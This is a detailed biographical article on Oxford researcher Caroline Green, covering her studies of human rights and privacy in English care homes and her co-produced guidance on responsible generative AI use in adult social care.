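# Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green: career and work on human rights, care and AI ethics

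## Education, posts and the move into AI ethics

Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green, who also publishes as Caroline Green, is a human rights researcher at the University of Oxford. She works mainly on how services for older and disabled adults should use artificial intelligence. She is Director of Research and Head of Public Engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. According to the Institute's *Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green*, she leads its fellowship programme and oversees research on AI's effects on society. She also co-leads the Oxford Project, a collaboration on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) in social care. In 2026 she launched Dedicate, a venture that advises and supports caregivers.

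The Institute for Ethics in AI belongs to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Most of the academics in its *Institute team* are philosophers or lawyers, but there are also a sociologist and a few computer scientists. The philosopher Edward Harcourt directs the Institute. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas was director when Green arrived.

Green's field, adult social care, is practical and personal support for adults with a disability, an illness or frailty, at home or in a care home. Most other countries call it long-term care. In England it is separate from the National Health Service. Some care home residents pay their own fees, local authorities pay for others, and a regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), inspects the providers. Care homes for older people in England have about 370,000 residents and nearly 380,000 workers, according to *Human Rights in Care Homes*, Green Templeton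 College's account of a talk Green gave at the Oxford college in November 2023. The sector usually calls those who receive support "people who draw on care".

Public accounts of care often describe its tasks but not how carers do them. The University of Oxford's profile *Dr Caroline Green is keeping social care human* (2025) uses the example of helping someone to shower, which can leave the person comfortable or ashamed depending on how the carer does it.

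Green's method is co-production, which means making guidance or a service with the people it affects, as equal contributors. In ordinary consultation, people give their opinions but someone else makes the decisions. In the Oxford profile, Green defends co-production partly because it "challenges existing power dynamics between groups of people". She also gives a practical reason, which is that researchers need people who draw on care, and their caregivers, to tell them which values are at stake, and technology firms to tell them how to design for those values. The university adds that co-production is difficult to do well.

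### From prisons to care homes

The University of Oxford's *Dr Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green* lists a law degree (LLB) from Edinburgh, an MSc in Human Rights from the London School of Economics, an MA in Investigative Journalism from City University in London and a PhD in Gerontology, the study of ageing, from King's College London. None of Green's four degrees is in philosophy or computing. Only the doctorate has published dates, 2016 to 2019, so the timing of the earlier degrees relative to Green's first jobs is unclear.

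Those jobs were in international development and human rights. Green began on a prison reform project in Bangladesh, according to King's College London's *Dr Caroline Green*. The Canadian National Institute on Ageing, where she is a fellow, names four early employers in its *Dr. Caroline Green*: the German government's development agency GIZ, the Council of Europe, Amnesty International and the United Nations refugee agency UNHCR. It gives no dates or job titles.

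GIZ had a prison project in Bangladesh that started in 2008. The German Institute for Human Rights describes the project's aims as reducing overcrowding and speeding up the release of people whose detention was unlawful or disproportionate. Green may well have worked on this project, though neither profile names it.

According to King's, Green then "became progressively interested in the rights of older people and social care". There is no record of what prompted this interest, but her reasons for staying with the subject are clearer. In the Oxford profile she points to "fundamental values of care" in the UK, many of which have the force of law, but the university adds that many people still do not get the care they need. Her doctorate was about this gap and the role human rights could play in English care homes.

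By March 2020 Green was a postdoctoral fellow at King's, in its research unit on the health and social care workforce. The National Institute for Health Research, a public funder, paid for the post through its South London research collaboration. Posts on the unit's blog, including her *Exploring the effects of the rise of living costs*, show that she was still there in 2022. Her subjects were close to the daily running of services: the health of women who work in home care, the reopening of day centres after the first Covid-19 lockdown, and the rising costs of small care homes. For one King's project, researchers asked managers of small care homes what helped or hindered them in going digital, but the project's description does not mention AI.

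### Oxford and the turn to AI

Green was at King's in 2022. By 2 November 2023, when she spoke at Green Templeton College, she held an early-career fellowship at the Institute and a second fellowship at Reuben College, one of Oxford's graduate colleges. Oxford has not published the date she arrived.

Her earliest known work on AI dates from a few weeks before that talk. The programme of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Care, Autonomy, and Technology Workshop, 25 September 2023* (2023) includes her paper on whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help people who look after a relative. Green had asked ChatGPT basic care questions and compared its answers with the advice of care professionals. Some questions concerned mental capacity, which is whether a person is legally able to make a particular decision. A carer who gets bad advice on this may override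 a choice the person had the right to make.

Green concluded that the chatbot filled a gap because it could answer at any hour, but that trained professionals needed to check the quality of its answers. She also thought that regulation would have to cover digital advice. Her abstract calls the study small and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT made mistakes, and the 2023 chatbot is long out of date. The study is more useful for showing where her interest in AI began, as Green noted that organisations supporting carers were already building language models into their services.

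She has not published an account of how she came to work on AI. Most likely, she took it up because the care sector, where she already worked, had begun to use chatbots before anyone had written rules for them.

At Oxford, she soon took part in wider debates about AI. The University of Oxford's *Dr Caroline Green*, a list of her talks, includes two AI panels within a week in November 2023, the first on why people expect more of machines than of themselves and the second on whether the existential threat from AI was overhyped. Tasioulas and Green (2023), *The EU’s AI Act at a Crossroads for Rights*, a joint article with the Institute's director, appeared on 4 December, two days before negotiators met to settle the European Union's law on AI.

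The draft law sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems and placed few or none on the rest. Apart from safety components in products that were already regulated, a system counted as high-risk only if its purpose appeared on a list. Tasioulas and Green thought the list was the flaw, because nobody can list in advance every use of AI that might violate someone's rights. It included software that prioritizes ambulance dispatch but not software that a family doctor uses to rank routine appointment requests, even if that software systematically discriminated against women or ethnic minorities. The European Commission could add items later, but only within areas that the law had already named.

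They also opposed a proposal from France, Germany and Italy to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other firms build products on, from mandatory rules. Under the exemption, smaller firms would carry the legal duties for models they had neither the expertise nor the access to check, and a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. Tasioulas and Green wanted these models to count as high-risk automatically. Because they did not expect the EU to give up its list of high-risk uses, they suggested as a fallback that the Act include the EU's existing ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI, as an article or a recital, so that the guidelines would apply to every system. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept a list of high-risk uses, but it put duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and one of its recitals refers to the guidelines.

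The article does not mention care for older people. It is a human rights lawyer's piece about AI in general, and it shows that Green did not come to the subject only through care homes. Her AI research also covers business. The Canadian institute, which already gives her title as Director of Research, describes her as studying what "responsible AI" means for companies and how they can work with the people affected to assess risks and opportunities. In 2017 she had published a related article on care home providers' public commitments to human rights, measured against the United Nations principles on business and human rights. However, none of the four publications that Oxford selects for her expert page is about AI in business, and the results of this research are hard to trace.

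### Director of Research

Oxford advertised the director's post on 10 May 2024, with applications due a month later. According to the advertisement (University of Oxford, 2024), the director would recruit and mentor the fellows of a new five-year programme and build relations with outside organisations and the public. Candidates did not have to be academics, but they needed "an outstanding record of achievement at an international level" on AI regulation.

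The date of Green's appointment as Director of Research is also unpublished, but it fell between June 2024, when applications closed, and November 2024. VODG's *Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green* (2024), a speaker's biography from a British association of disability charities, lists her as a research fellow on 2 April 2024. So does The Care Workers’ Charity's *Groundbreaking Guidance on Responsible AI Use in Adult Social Care* (2024), which advertised an event on 16 September. The same charity quotes her as Director of Research in *Launch of New Guidance and Statement of Expectations by Care Workers* (2024), an undated announcement that was online by November. Green took over the programme about a year after her first known work on AI. By May 2025 she had also become Head of Public Engagement and a Senior Research Fellow in Social Sciences at Jesus College.

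The programme is the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which Oxford launched in March 2025 with money from the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation. It brings people from universities, government, campaigning and the arts to work on particular problems in AI ethics, and it aims to influence regulation and industry practice as well as public awareness. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025) introduced four first fellows:

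- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, on putting AI ethics frameworks into practice
- Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School, on AI prediction and people's aversion to it
- Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, on bias in AI systems
- Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, on digital human rights

The list has since become much more varied. By October 2026 the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Meet Our Fellows* included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Marietje Schaake, who works on the unchecked power of digital technology; and Angela Oduor Lungati, who runs the Kenyan open-source organisation Ushahidi. Some fellows work close to Green's field. Alistair Stephenson comes from the National Domestic Workers Alliance in the United States, and the artist Kit Green is making performances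 about AI in therapy and elder care.

The other half of Green's title is public engagement. In *The future of AI in social care*, an interview with the care software company Birdie, she described the job as building bridges to "people who think that institutions like Oxford aren't for them". The job includes press work, such as a 2025 interview with Al Jazeera on care homes adopting AI and a 2026 appearance on a *Financial Times* podcast about robots as a remedy for loneliness, both listed in the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *News*.

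Green also hosts the programme's podcast, *Accelerating AI Ethics*. The University of Oxford's page *Caroline Green* lists twelve episodes, including a trailer, between August 2025 and June 2026. Several guests are fellows or colleagues. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the Institute, talked about the influence that technology companies gain by making predictions. Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Isabelle Ferreras talked about giving workers a say in how AI enters their workplaces. In one episode, the Institute's communications manager interviewed Green about a trip to India, where she met the Dalai Lama and discussed Buddhist ethics and AI.

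An early episode, Green and Tang (2025), shows her manner as a host. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and a fellow of the programme, described online consultations in which large groups found unexpected points of agreement. Green asked about people who do not use the internet, with whom she said she works a lot. Tang replied that Taiwan treats broadband as a human right and makes telecoms companies share the cost of reaching remote places, and that young people act as go-betweens for older people who prefer to stay offline. Green welcomed the answer and changed the subject. She did not ask about older people who have no young relative nearby, a fairly common situation in social care.

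She later returned to human relationships, asking how worried Tang was about people who fall in love with chatbots. Tang thought it depended on the system's design. It can help shy people pay more attention to each other, or it can isolate them. Near the end, Green asked whether the world needs more governance to stop very powerful AI systems that develop without human input, and noted that no global governance yet exists to prevent them. Tang offered a partial precedent, the broad agreement among nuclear powers to keep AI out of launch decisions. Green rarely contests a guest's answer, so the podcast is better evidence of her concerns than of how she would argue for them. She and Tang continued their conversation off air, and in a second episode Green and Tang (2025) announced that they were writing a book together.

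## Studies of human rights in care homes

Before she worked on AI, Green spent almost ten years studying what human rights mean in care homes. In *Human rights in care homes for older people* (2023), the slides for her Green Templeton talk, she traces this work back to 2014, when she began asking care home staff in Germany how they understood human rights in relation to good care. Her studies in England rely mostly on documents and interviews, which are good evidence of what homes promise and what people in them think, but much weaker evidence of how staff treat residents day to day.

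The Human Rights Act 1998 is the main human rights law in Britain. It lets people enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts. It covers the right to life, the right to private and family life and freedom from degrading treatment, all of which can be at risk in a care home. But the Act binds public authorities, and most English care homes are commercial businesses.

### What care home companies promise

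Green's first paper on England therefore used a standard written for companies, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011, but they are not a treaty and no court enforces them. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by businesses, businesses must respect human rights even where the state is lax, and victims must have access to a remedy. A company that follows them publishes a human rights commitment, checks regularly where its work could harm people's rights, and puts right any harm it causes.

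Green analysed 70 websites of England's largest commercial care home providers for *Exploring care home providers’ public commitments to human rights* (2017). Many made strong commitments to values, but she concluded that these "may or may not" amount to a commitment to human rights. A promise of dignity, for instance, overlaps with human rights law but does not commit a company to any checks or remedies.

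Green calls for a debate about what the UN principles could add in English care homes. She does not grade the providers against the principles, and says she is making no value judgement about their communications. She notes that the websites are marketing, so they cannot show whether a home acts on its values.

Website reviews give firmer results when they look for something specific that ought to be public. For *How Care Home Groups in the UK signpost older people* (2025), the Older People's Advocacy Alliance searched care home groups' websites for references to independent advocacy, meaning help from someone outside the home when a resident wants to speak up. These references were very difficult to find on most of the sites. The same kind of search would suit explicit human rights policies, since the UN principles ask companies to publish them.

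To learn about conduct inside homes, researchers need documents that the provider did not write. *Expendable Rights*, a study of care homes during the Covid-19 pandemic, drew on 36 reports by the official bodies that monitor places of detention in 20 European countries. Green took a similar approach at King's with Jill Manthorpe and Stephen Martineau, studying London's Safeguarding Adults Reviews from 2017 to 2020. These are inquiries into cases where an adult with care needs died or came to harm. Green's summary of their report concerns mental health services, not care homes. The reviews have the opposite bias to a company website because they cover only cases that went badly.

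In January 2018 Green took the position her paper had avoided, arguing in the opinion article *The Government Must Do More to Protect Human Rights in Care Homes* that the government has the main responsibility for residents' rights and had left a gap in their protection. Under section 73 of the Care Act 2014, residents can rely on the Human Rights Act against a private home if a local authority arranged their care or pays for any of it. Residents who arrange and pay for everything themselves may have no such claim. Green thought this difference might break the Convention's ban on discrimination.

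The gap may be large. Green's 2023 slides cite official figures that class 49% of care home residents in England, about 180,000 people, as self-funders. The law does cover self-funders whose care a council arranged. When self-funders complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, it can also apply other rules, such as the regulation on dignity, privacy and autonomy that it cites in *Human Rights*.

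Councils pay low fees, so some homes struggle to keep up their standards and may charge self-funders more to make up the difference. Green thought these higher charges might also be discrimination. This argument looks harder to sustain in law, because the Convention bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of its other rights, and it contains no right to a fair price for care.

### Privacy behind a bedroom door

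Green, Manthorpe and the gerontologist Anthea Tinker searched existing research for what staff should do to uphold residents' right to privacy. Their *Respecting care home residents’ right to privacy* (2018) is a scoping review, a systematic search that maps the evidence on a question. It included 12 articles.

The studies treated privacy as a matter of physical space, of relationships and of personal data. From them the review draws three points of good practice:

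- Homes should offer single bedrooms, which residents can furnish with their own belongings and come to regard as theirs.
- Residents should be able to choose when and how they spend time in their rooms.
- Staff should respect that space, for example by knocking or by agreeing with the resident when they may come in.

Some of the studies also raised privacy in shared areas, including the use of surveillance cameras.

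The advice is modest and usable, and a manager could check most of it by walking through the home. But a review of good practice cannot show how many homes follow it. *Respecting privacy in care services*, published a year later in 2019, is much more critical. It argues that residential care severely compromises privacy in a broad sense, which includes more than data privacy. It too calls for research into the extent of the violations.

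### What residents, relatives and staff think

In her doctoral thesis, *The potential role of human rights and the right to privacy* (2020), Green examined whether human rights could improve life in care homes. An ethics committee reviewed her study plan in 2017, and the Health Research Authority then published it. The plan had three phases. Green would first read theories of human rights and of ageing, then interview experts and analyse inspection reports to see whether the Care Quality Commission dealt with human rights, and finally interview staff, residents and relatives in four care homes. The plan does not mention privacy, so the second half of the title probably came later.

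This design was better than a website review because Green could compare what inspectors wrote with what people in the homes told her. But four homes are too few to represent a sector of thousands, and managers who let in a human rights researcher may well run better homes than average.

Green found in her thesis that people approach human rights in many different ways. She drew on this finding to create three teaching tools with the British Institute of Human Rights, My Home Life Scotland, the consultancy Wee Culture and her King's colleague Kritika Samsi. As she explains in *Toolkit for reflection on human rights in the context of social care* (2020), users take a personality test to find out whether they are a reformist, a lawyer, a practitioner, a visionary or a mix of these. On a creative page, they describe a person called "Human Rights" in words and pictures, and in a dice game they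 tell stories from work or private life. The tools are meant to start a conversation before a training session or a meeting. Green called them a work in progress and asked users for feedback.

The 2023 slides give the fullest account of what people told her, drawing on about 150 interviews from four studies. The studies included research on human rights in care homes and on notices to quit, which homes use to tell residents to leave. Many of the people she quotes associated human rights with something bad. One relative called living in a home "humanitarian incarceration". A staff member thought human rights rules were for failing homes, such as those that put every resident in incontinence pads because it was easier. One resident said "I don't think we've got any human rights", blamed the government, and added that human rights did not matter in the home because residents were safe there.

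Others did not know how to apply them. A manager said that if a resident was found bleeding, the home had breached its duty of care, but if staff stopped a resident from walking alone in the garden, they had violated human rights: "We can't win, it's an impossible situation." A staff member remembered a man with infected legs who refused to wash, developed gangrene and died of septic shock. English law required staff to accept his refusal if he was able to make that decision. If he was not, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 let them act in his best interests, even against his will, in the least restrictive way they could. At least some of the confusion Green found was therefore about existing law, and better training could reduce it.

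One of her two remedies is training, which Green Templeton College notes could include residents. The other is to change how people think of care homes. English law and inspection have been shaped by the view that a care home is an institution, something like a prison, and that human rights protect an independent individual from the people who run it. Green prefers to see it as an "intimately relational" place, where people who did not choose each other live and work together amid grief, jealousy, affection and staff shortages. In her view, human rights set the terms for good relationships, and homes are partners in protecting those rights.

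The interviews support her claim that talk of violations puts people off, but they give less support to her claim that a relational approach would protect residents better. One resident complained that researchers come to talk about human rights, then leave, and "nothing changes for us". This is a complaint about power, which friendlier language would not resolve. Residents who are neglected by staff also need someone to call the neglect a violation. The quotations come from studies with different questions, so they cannot show how common each opinion was.

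In *A randomised controlled trial to evaluate the impact of a human rights based approach*, Kinderman, Butchard and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment testing whether the approach improves dementia care in hospital wards and care homes. They used a cluster design, which allocates whole wards and homes at random, and compared the quality of care and residents' well-being. According to *Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Flexibility are Key Influences* (2025), a focus group study of dementia care homes, earlier research on the approach found no significant improvement in the quality of care. This weakens the argument that homes should adopt the approach to improve care, though residents' rights remain just as binding.

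### Technology in small care homes

Green's earliest known study of technology was about ordinary software and came out in November 2022, about ten months before her first known work on AI. At the time, the government wanted 80% of registered care providers to use digital care records by March 2024. Green and Palvi Dodhia, a director of the care home company Serene Care, asked what helped and hindered managers in groups of up to five homes as they digitalised. King's College London's *Facilitators and barriers in the digitalisation of care homes* describes interviews and a survey in May and June 2022, followed by a meeting where providers and managers discussed the results. The NHS Transformation Directorate, which was to use the findings, collaborated on the study.

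*Small care home providers and digitalisation* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green and Dodhia, 2022) lists three main difficulties. Managers found the funding system unfit for purpose and felt burdened by its red tape. They struggled to choose software from a "product maze", and then to install it and get technical support. Staff needed training, and some worried about learning new systems.

Dodhia's company was a small provider, running three homes in 2023. She therefore knew these problems at first hand, but as a co-author she also belonged to the group that stood to gain from easier funding. The study covers managers' views of buying and using software but does not establish whether residents benefited from it. Green combined her two subjects, technology and rights, only later, in guidance that draws on the same human rights to define responsible AI use.

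### A right to a care supporter

During the pandemic, care homes shut out relatives for months. In response, campaigners demanded a legal right to a "care supporter", a relative or friend whom a person could nominate to be with them at all times in any health or care setting. In 2021 the government had introduced an "essential caregiver" role for care homes, but it was difficult to put into practice.

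In 2022 Green started the Human Rights and Social Care Forum, a series of public discussions that helped bring campaigners and researchers together. According to King's College London's *New website on human rights in social care* (2022), the forum met three times that year to discuss equality and dignity in care homes, translating human rights law into policy, and care at home. Speakers at the first meeting included Donald Macaskill, head of the care providers' body Scottish Care, and Diane Mayhew of the campaign group Rights for Residents.

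Mayhew then advised the King's study of the proposed right, as did Julia Jones of John's Campaign, which was also calling for the right. Samsi led the study from January 2023 to March 2024, with Green on the team. King's College London's *The right to a care supporter* gives the study's aim as finding out what health and care workers, carers and people with dementia thought would help or hinder the right in practice. The study did not test whether the right was a good idea. Participants wanted accessible information about the campaign and the role, so the team made a short animation with people who draw on care.

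The Health Research Authority's *The right to a care supporter study version 1* describes plans to interview 25 carers and five people with dementia for one part of the study. The five had to be able to consent to taking part. This is a normal ethical safeguard, but it left the people who would hold the right heavily outnumbered by the relatives who would use it to visit them, even though a resident may not want visits from the person who most wants to come.

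The law changed while the study was still running. A bill to make visiting a legal right, known as Gloria's Law, reached the House of Commons in June 2023. The government instead introduced a weaker measure, Regulation 9A, that December, and it took effect in April 2024. It requires care homes, hospitals and hospices to allow visits unless exceptional circumstances make them unsafe, but it gives residents no right to name a supporter. The government had already consulted the public in 2023, so there is little reason to credit the King's study with the change.

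The government's *Review of Regulation 9A* (2026) found mixed results. Of the individuals who answered its call for evidence, 31% had experienced restrictions since the regulation began, and only 23% of those who challenged a restriction felt the problem was resolved. People with a grievance were more likely to respond, so the true rate of restrictions may be lower. Respondents strongly agreed that the rules should distinguish care supporters from ordinary visitors. Ministers promised to explore legislation "when parliamentary time allows".

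Green had doubts about a right to a care supporter even while she was studying it. In her 2023 slides, she used it as an example of inventing new rights, alongside a tendency to pick out some human rights as relevant to care homes and neglect the rest. She also quoted a member of the public who asked what would happen to people who have nobody to be their supporter. Many residents get no family visits, and some have outlived their friends and children. A right to nominate someone would not help them unless the state or the home also had to find them a supporter.

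## Guidance and tools made with the care sector

In a pilot study at Oxford, Green found that some care providers were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to write care plans, which tell staff what help a person needs and how to give it. According to Reuben College's *AI in Social Care event at Reuben opens up discussion*, staff might type a person's private details into the chatbot, and carers might unintentionally harm someone by following faulty advice. The college also saw benefits, including less paperwork and better help for people without medical training who look after a relative. It does not give the number of providers or the study's method, so it is unclear how common the practice was.

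Care providers, families and software firms had no guidelines on any of this at the time. In the University of Oxford's *Experts call for responsible use of generative AI in adult social care*, Green argued that guidelines were needed quickly and that everyone affected should take part in developing them. She tried to achieve both through the Oxford Project.

### From the first roundtable to the 2025 summit

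About thirty organisations and individuals met at Reuben College on 1 February 2024. Green organised the meeting with the college, Casson Consulting and Digital Care Hub, which helps care providers use technology. Katie Thorn of Digital Care Hub and Daniel Casson became her co-leads.

In a joint statement published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024), the group called for a shared framework by that autumn. They wanted it to start from a definition of care centred on human rights and trusting relationships. They agreed that AI's main purpose should be to improve care and help people live more independently. The framework was not ready until March 2025, about six months later than planned.

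The list of endorsers has 26 entries, many of them associations of care providers. Some, such as the Access Group and System C, sell software to the sector. None is obviously an organisation run by people who draw on care, though the group promised to involve them in the next stage.

Care workers had their own roundtable in mid-May 2024, with a charity for care workers as the main organiser. The result, The Care Workers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024), is probably the most concrete document to come out of the Project. The workers begin with their jobs, describing whole days without a break, unpaid training, and sexual and verbal abuse. They thought AI could assist them but not replace them, and they set conditions:

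- Employers should have clear policies on AI, and take full responsibility for any harm if staff followed them.
- Employers should provide training and work devices, and cover any data or software costs.
- Developers should involve care workers in designing products, pay them for it and be open about what the products cannot do.
- Local authorities and policy makers should balance spending on AI with more money for care workers' pay and training.
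- Regulators should train their inspectors in the responsible use of AI.

Other working groups brought together people who draw on care, care providers and technology suppliers. Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026) recounts in *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI* that each group met three to five times and began with members' own experiences of AI before trying to define anything. Each group chose what it would write. Unpaid carers and people who draw on care, for example, helped to produce Think Local Act Personal's *Principles and priorities for the responsible use of Generative AI* (2025), which identifies problems for the government and regulators to deal with urgently. Another group, set up to oversee co-production, scrutinised everything the others wrote. Finally, more than 50 participants met in person to debate the definition and the guidance.

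The Project presented the results at the AI in Social Care Summit in Oxford on 27 March 2025, which drew over 150 people. Stephen Kinnock, then the care minister, sent a video message of support. Rivers (2025) reports in *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025* that the speakers did not all agree. Kate Hamblin, who directs the Centre for Care, a research centre, argued that people cannot meaningfully consent to the use of their data when AI systems are biased and opaque. John Boyle, a consultant who had led one of the working groups, wanted people to share more personal data because he thought personalised care depends on it and the risks were worth taking. Peter Zein, who advises Kent Council from his own experience of care, said he could not have addressed the summit without technology, but that manufacturers forget people who cannot speak or use their fingers.

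### The definition and the documents around it

Green, Thorn, Boyle, Kate Jopling and Casson wrote the Project's white paper, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, which describes the situation in April 2025. It defines responsible use of AI in care as use that supports the fundamental values of care and does not "undermine, harm or unfairly breach" them. It lists these values as human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing.

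The authors call this a value-led approach. They first asked what good care offers people, and then what AI could add to it or put at risk. The usual alternative is to start from a problem, such as staff shortages, and look for a tool to solve it. The order matters because a tool can solve the stated problem and still make care worse. For example, software could halve the time spent writing notes, but an employer might use the time saved to cut staff, which was one of the participants' fears.

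The definition is less helpful when its values conflict. A motion sensor in a bedroom may let someone live alone for longer but take away some of their privacy, and the definition does not rank independence above or below human rights. The word "unfairly" also implies that some breaches are fair, without indicating who decides. This is a common weakness in statements that many groups have to agree on. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues, 2026) later presented the approach to an academic audience.

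For the white paper, the Project interviewed care workers and listened to providers, family carers and people who draw on care. Many care workers had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure of the rules. Those who had started were using it to write care plans, activity plans, meeting notes and letters, and this was especially common among workers whose first language is not English. Some people used chatbots to check a person's symptoms, and some for support with their own mental health. They valued the help with paperwork but worried that they did not understand the technology's limits or might break data protection rules. The white paper gives no figures for these uses.

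The authors add risks of their own. A chatbot can invent facts, repeat biases from its training data or recommend a practice that the care sector has since abandoned. If asked how to help someone up after a fall, it may give a plausible answer that isn't the safest one. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so such errors are probably rarer. But even a very good model has no information about a particular resident except what staff give it.

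The guidance consists of "I" and "we" statements describing what good use of AI would look like from different people's points of view. People who draw on care or work in it can use the "I" statements to check whether others are using a technology responsibly. Care providers and technology firms can ask whether the "we" statements are true of them. According to Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI*, the statements do not necessarily reflect what people experience now. Green lists eleven areas the guidance covers, including choice and control, training, data privacy, human contact, bias and sustainable technology.

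Technology suppliers wrote a separate pledge, and several had signed it by the time of the summit. A 2026 presentation by Thorn and Casson lists its headings, which include ethical innovation, responsible use of data, transparency and accountability. Suppliers can sign up to all of these without telling buyers how often their products make mistakes.

The white paper ends with six calls for action:

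1. Everyone involved should use the "I" and "we" statements.
2. People working on generative AI in care should keep collaborating, including on cybersecurity and environmental impact, which the Project had not resolved.
3. UK governments and regulators should create enforceable rules, and governments should make one body responsible for closing the gaps in regulation.
4. Governments should build up the support that inclusive innovation in care needs.
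5. Governments should encourage new business models, because the people whose data goes into a technology do not always share in its rewards.
6. The Department of Health and Social Care should base its promised technology standards on ethics and existing law, including human rights law.

Four of the six are addressed to governments. The Project could write guidance, but it had no power to make anyone follow it.

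### A care plan drafted by a chatbot

A care worker who is still learning English might want to ask a chatbot for a first draft of a care plan for a new resident, a woman with early dementia who has fallen twice.

According to the care workers' own guidance, a worker who wants to use a chatbot should first ask her employer for written permission and the terms for using it. If the care home has no policy, she could be liable for whatever goes wrong. She also needs some training in what chatbots do badly.

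People at the first roundtable considered it irresponsible to use AI without the informed consent of the person it concerns. The values of choice and control also support this, so someone should explain the tool to the resident and let her refuse it. The Project has no clear answer for a resident who cannot make that decision herself. According to the white paper, nobody had yet settled what AI means for the law on mental capacity.

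The care workers' guidance rules out entering names or other sensitive or identifying details into products like ChatGPT. But a care plan is useful only if it is personal. A request for "a plan for a woman with dementia who falls" will produce general advice on footwear and lighting, and nothing about her getting up at five every morning because she used to run a bakery. Adding such details improves the plan but makes the resident easier to identify. An employer could reduce the problem by buying a care-specific product with proper data protection, but would still have to check the supplier's claims.

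When the draft arrives, the worker must check each suggestion against current good practice and what she knows of the resident. She should also look for bias, such as an assumption that a woman with dementia cannot go outside alone. If the worker misses a mistake and the resident falls again, the care workers would hold the employer fully responsible, provided the worker had followed its procedures. The white paper instead presents responsibility as shared by developers, governments and users, which is reasonable as a principle but gives a family little idea whom to complain to.

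Finally, the home should find out whether using the chatbot helped the resident. The chatbot saved time only if checking its draft took less time than writing the plan would have. If it did, under the value-led approach the home must also ask whether staff spent the saved time with residents.

### From the summit to official guidance

The Institute for Ethics in AI brought care sector leaders together again at Balliol College on 16 December 2025 to review the guidance and plan a second summit for 26 March 2026. The alliance that Green had announced in 2025 launched in July 2026 as the AI Alliance in Care, which its founders describe as a community of good practice. It produces recommendations for technology companies and care providers, according to the University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026), while a separate initiative with the American group FamTech.org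 deals with the most advanced AI models. The Alliance was also a partner in a free training day for care providers in November 2026. techUK's *AI in social care* advertised the day as covering how to choose a use for AI, run a small pilot and manage the risks.

Dedicate, Green's 2026 venture for caregivers, returns to the subject of her 2023 ChatGPT study. At the time, she called for professionals to check ChatGPT's advice, and it is fair to hold Dedicate to the same standard.

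The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care*, published on 29 September 2026, names the Oxford Project in its opening summary and links to the Project's guidance, so a manager looking for official advice will find the Project's work immediately. On 23 October the Institute announced that the Project's outputs "are part of the official government guidance for social care", which is a stronger description than the department's document supports. The link does not make the definition a government standard, and the department's advice on care plans uses neither the definition nor the "I" and "we" statements. The department tells providers that a member of staff must review any plan that AI helped to write, and that evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans is "currently limited".

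The department is more enthusiastic about other technology. It compares AI sensors to humans and says they can "think independently", whereas the white paper stresses that language models have no understanding of the world. Managers need to know how often a particular product gets things wrong, and neither claim helps much with that.

A second official document, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), was published jointly with the health department on 20 November 2026. It covers children's and adults' services and is mainly for local authorities. It is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties. Ministers want it to be the single national reference point on AI in social care. Neither the publication page nor the ministers' announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*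 (2026), mentions the Oxford Project.

The announcement starts with efficiency, the approach the Project had argued against. Its main evidence is a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut social workers' administrative time by 63%. The average time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half, which is a real gain. The assessment conversation also got shorter, from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. Ministers count this as a saving too, but the conversation is when a person explains what help they need. The time alone doesn't show whether shorter conversations are better focused or leave things out.

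The white paper criticised CQC for publishing no clear guidance. The regulator has since set out its position in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated on 21 May 2026. It says it does not assess or approve particular technologies. It applies its existing regulations, including those on consent, dignity and safe care, and expects providers to follow a list of principles. Under these, AI may support human decisions but not replace them, people should have non-digital routes to care if they need them, and there must be clear ways to deal with any harm. Using AI does not in itself raise or lower a provider's rating. CQC says it aligned the principles with those of the British Medical Association and the World Health Organisation, and does not mention the Oxford Project. It may write more specific guidance later.

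These principles overlap heavily with the Project's, but it is hard to tell how much the Project influenced them, because most groups that think about AI in care arrive at human oversight, transparency and training. The Project's clearest policy achievement is that the government now refers care providers to guidance that people who draw on care helped to write.

### How strong the evidence is

Co-production is a good way to find out what people value and what they fear. Software designers might not have thought of Zein's point about people who cannot speak or use their hands, or of care workers who have to use their own phones. Co-production can also show where groups disagree. Green reports that some people who draw on care doubted that AI would serve them rather than policy makers and providers. She also reports that participants worried about co-production becoming mere rhetoric. The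 Project published these tensions along with the points of agreement.

The Project cannot show how common an opinion is, because its participants were not a representative sample. Any organisation or individual could join, which favours people with time, confidence and an interest in AI. The number of contributors is also uncertain. Care Talk gives over 50, the white paper over 70 and Green more than 100, perhaps because they count different stages. No one has published how many of the contributors draw on care.

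Technology suppliers took part throughout, with special terms in the steering group meant to prevent them from gaining an unfair commercial advantage. Their involvement made the pledge possible and let other members question them, but it also gave companies with products to sell a say in what counts as responsible. Green thinks the design of the process kept commercial interests from dominating, but she was one of its organisers and so is not an independent judge.

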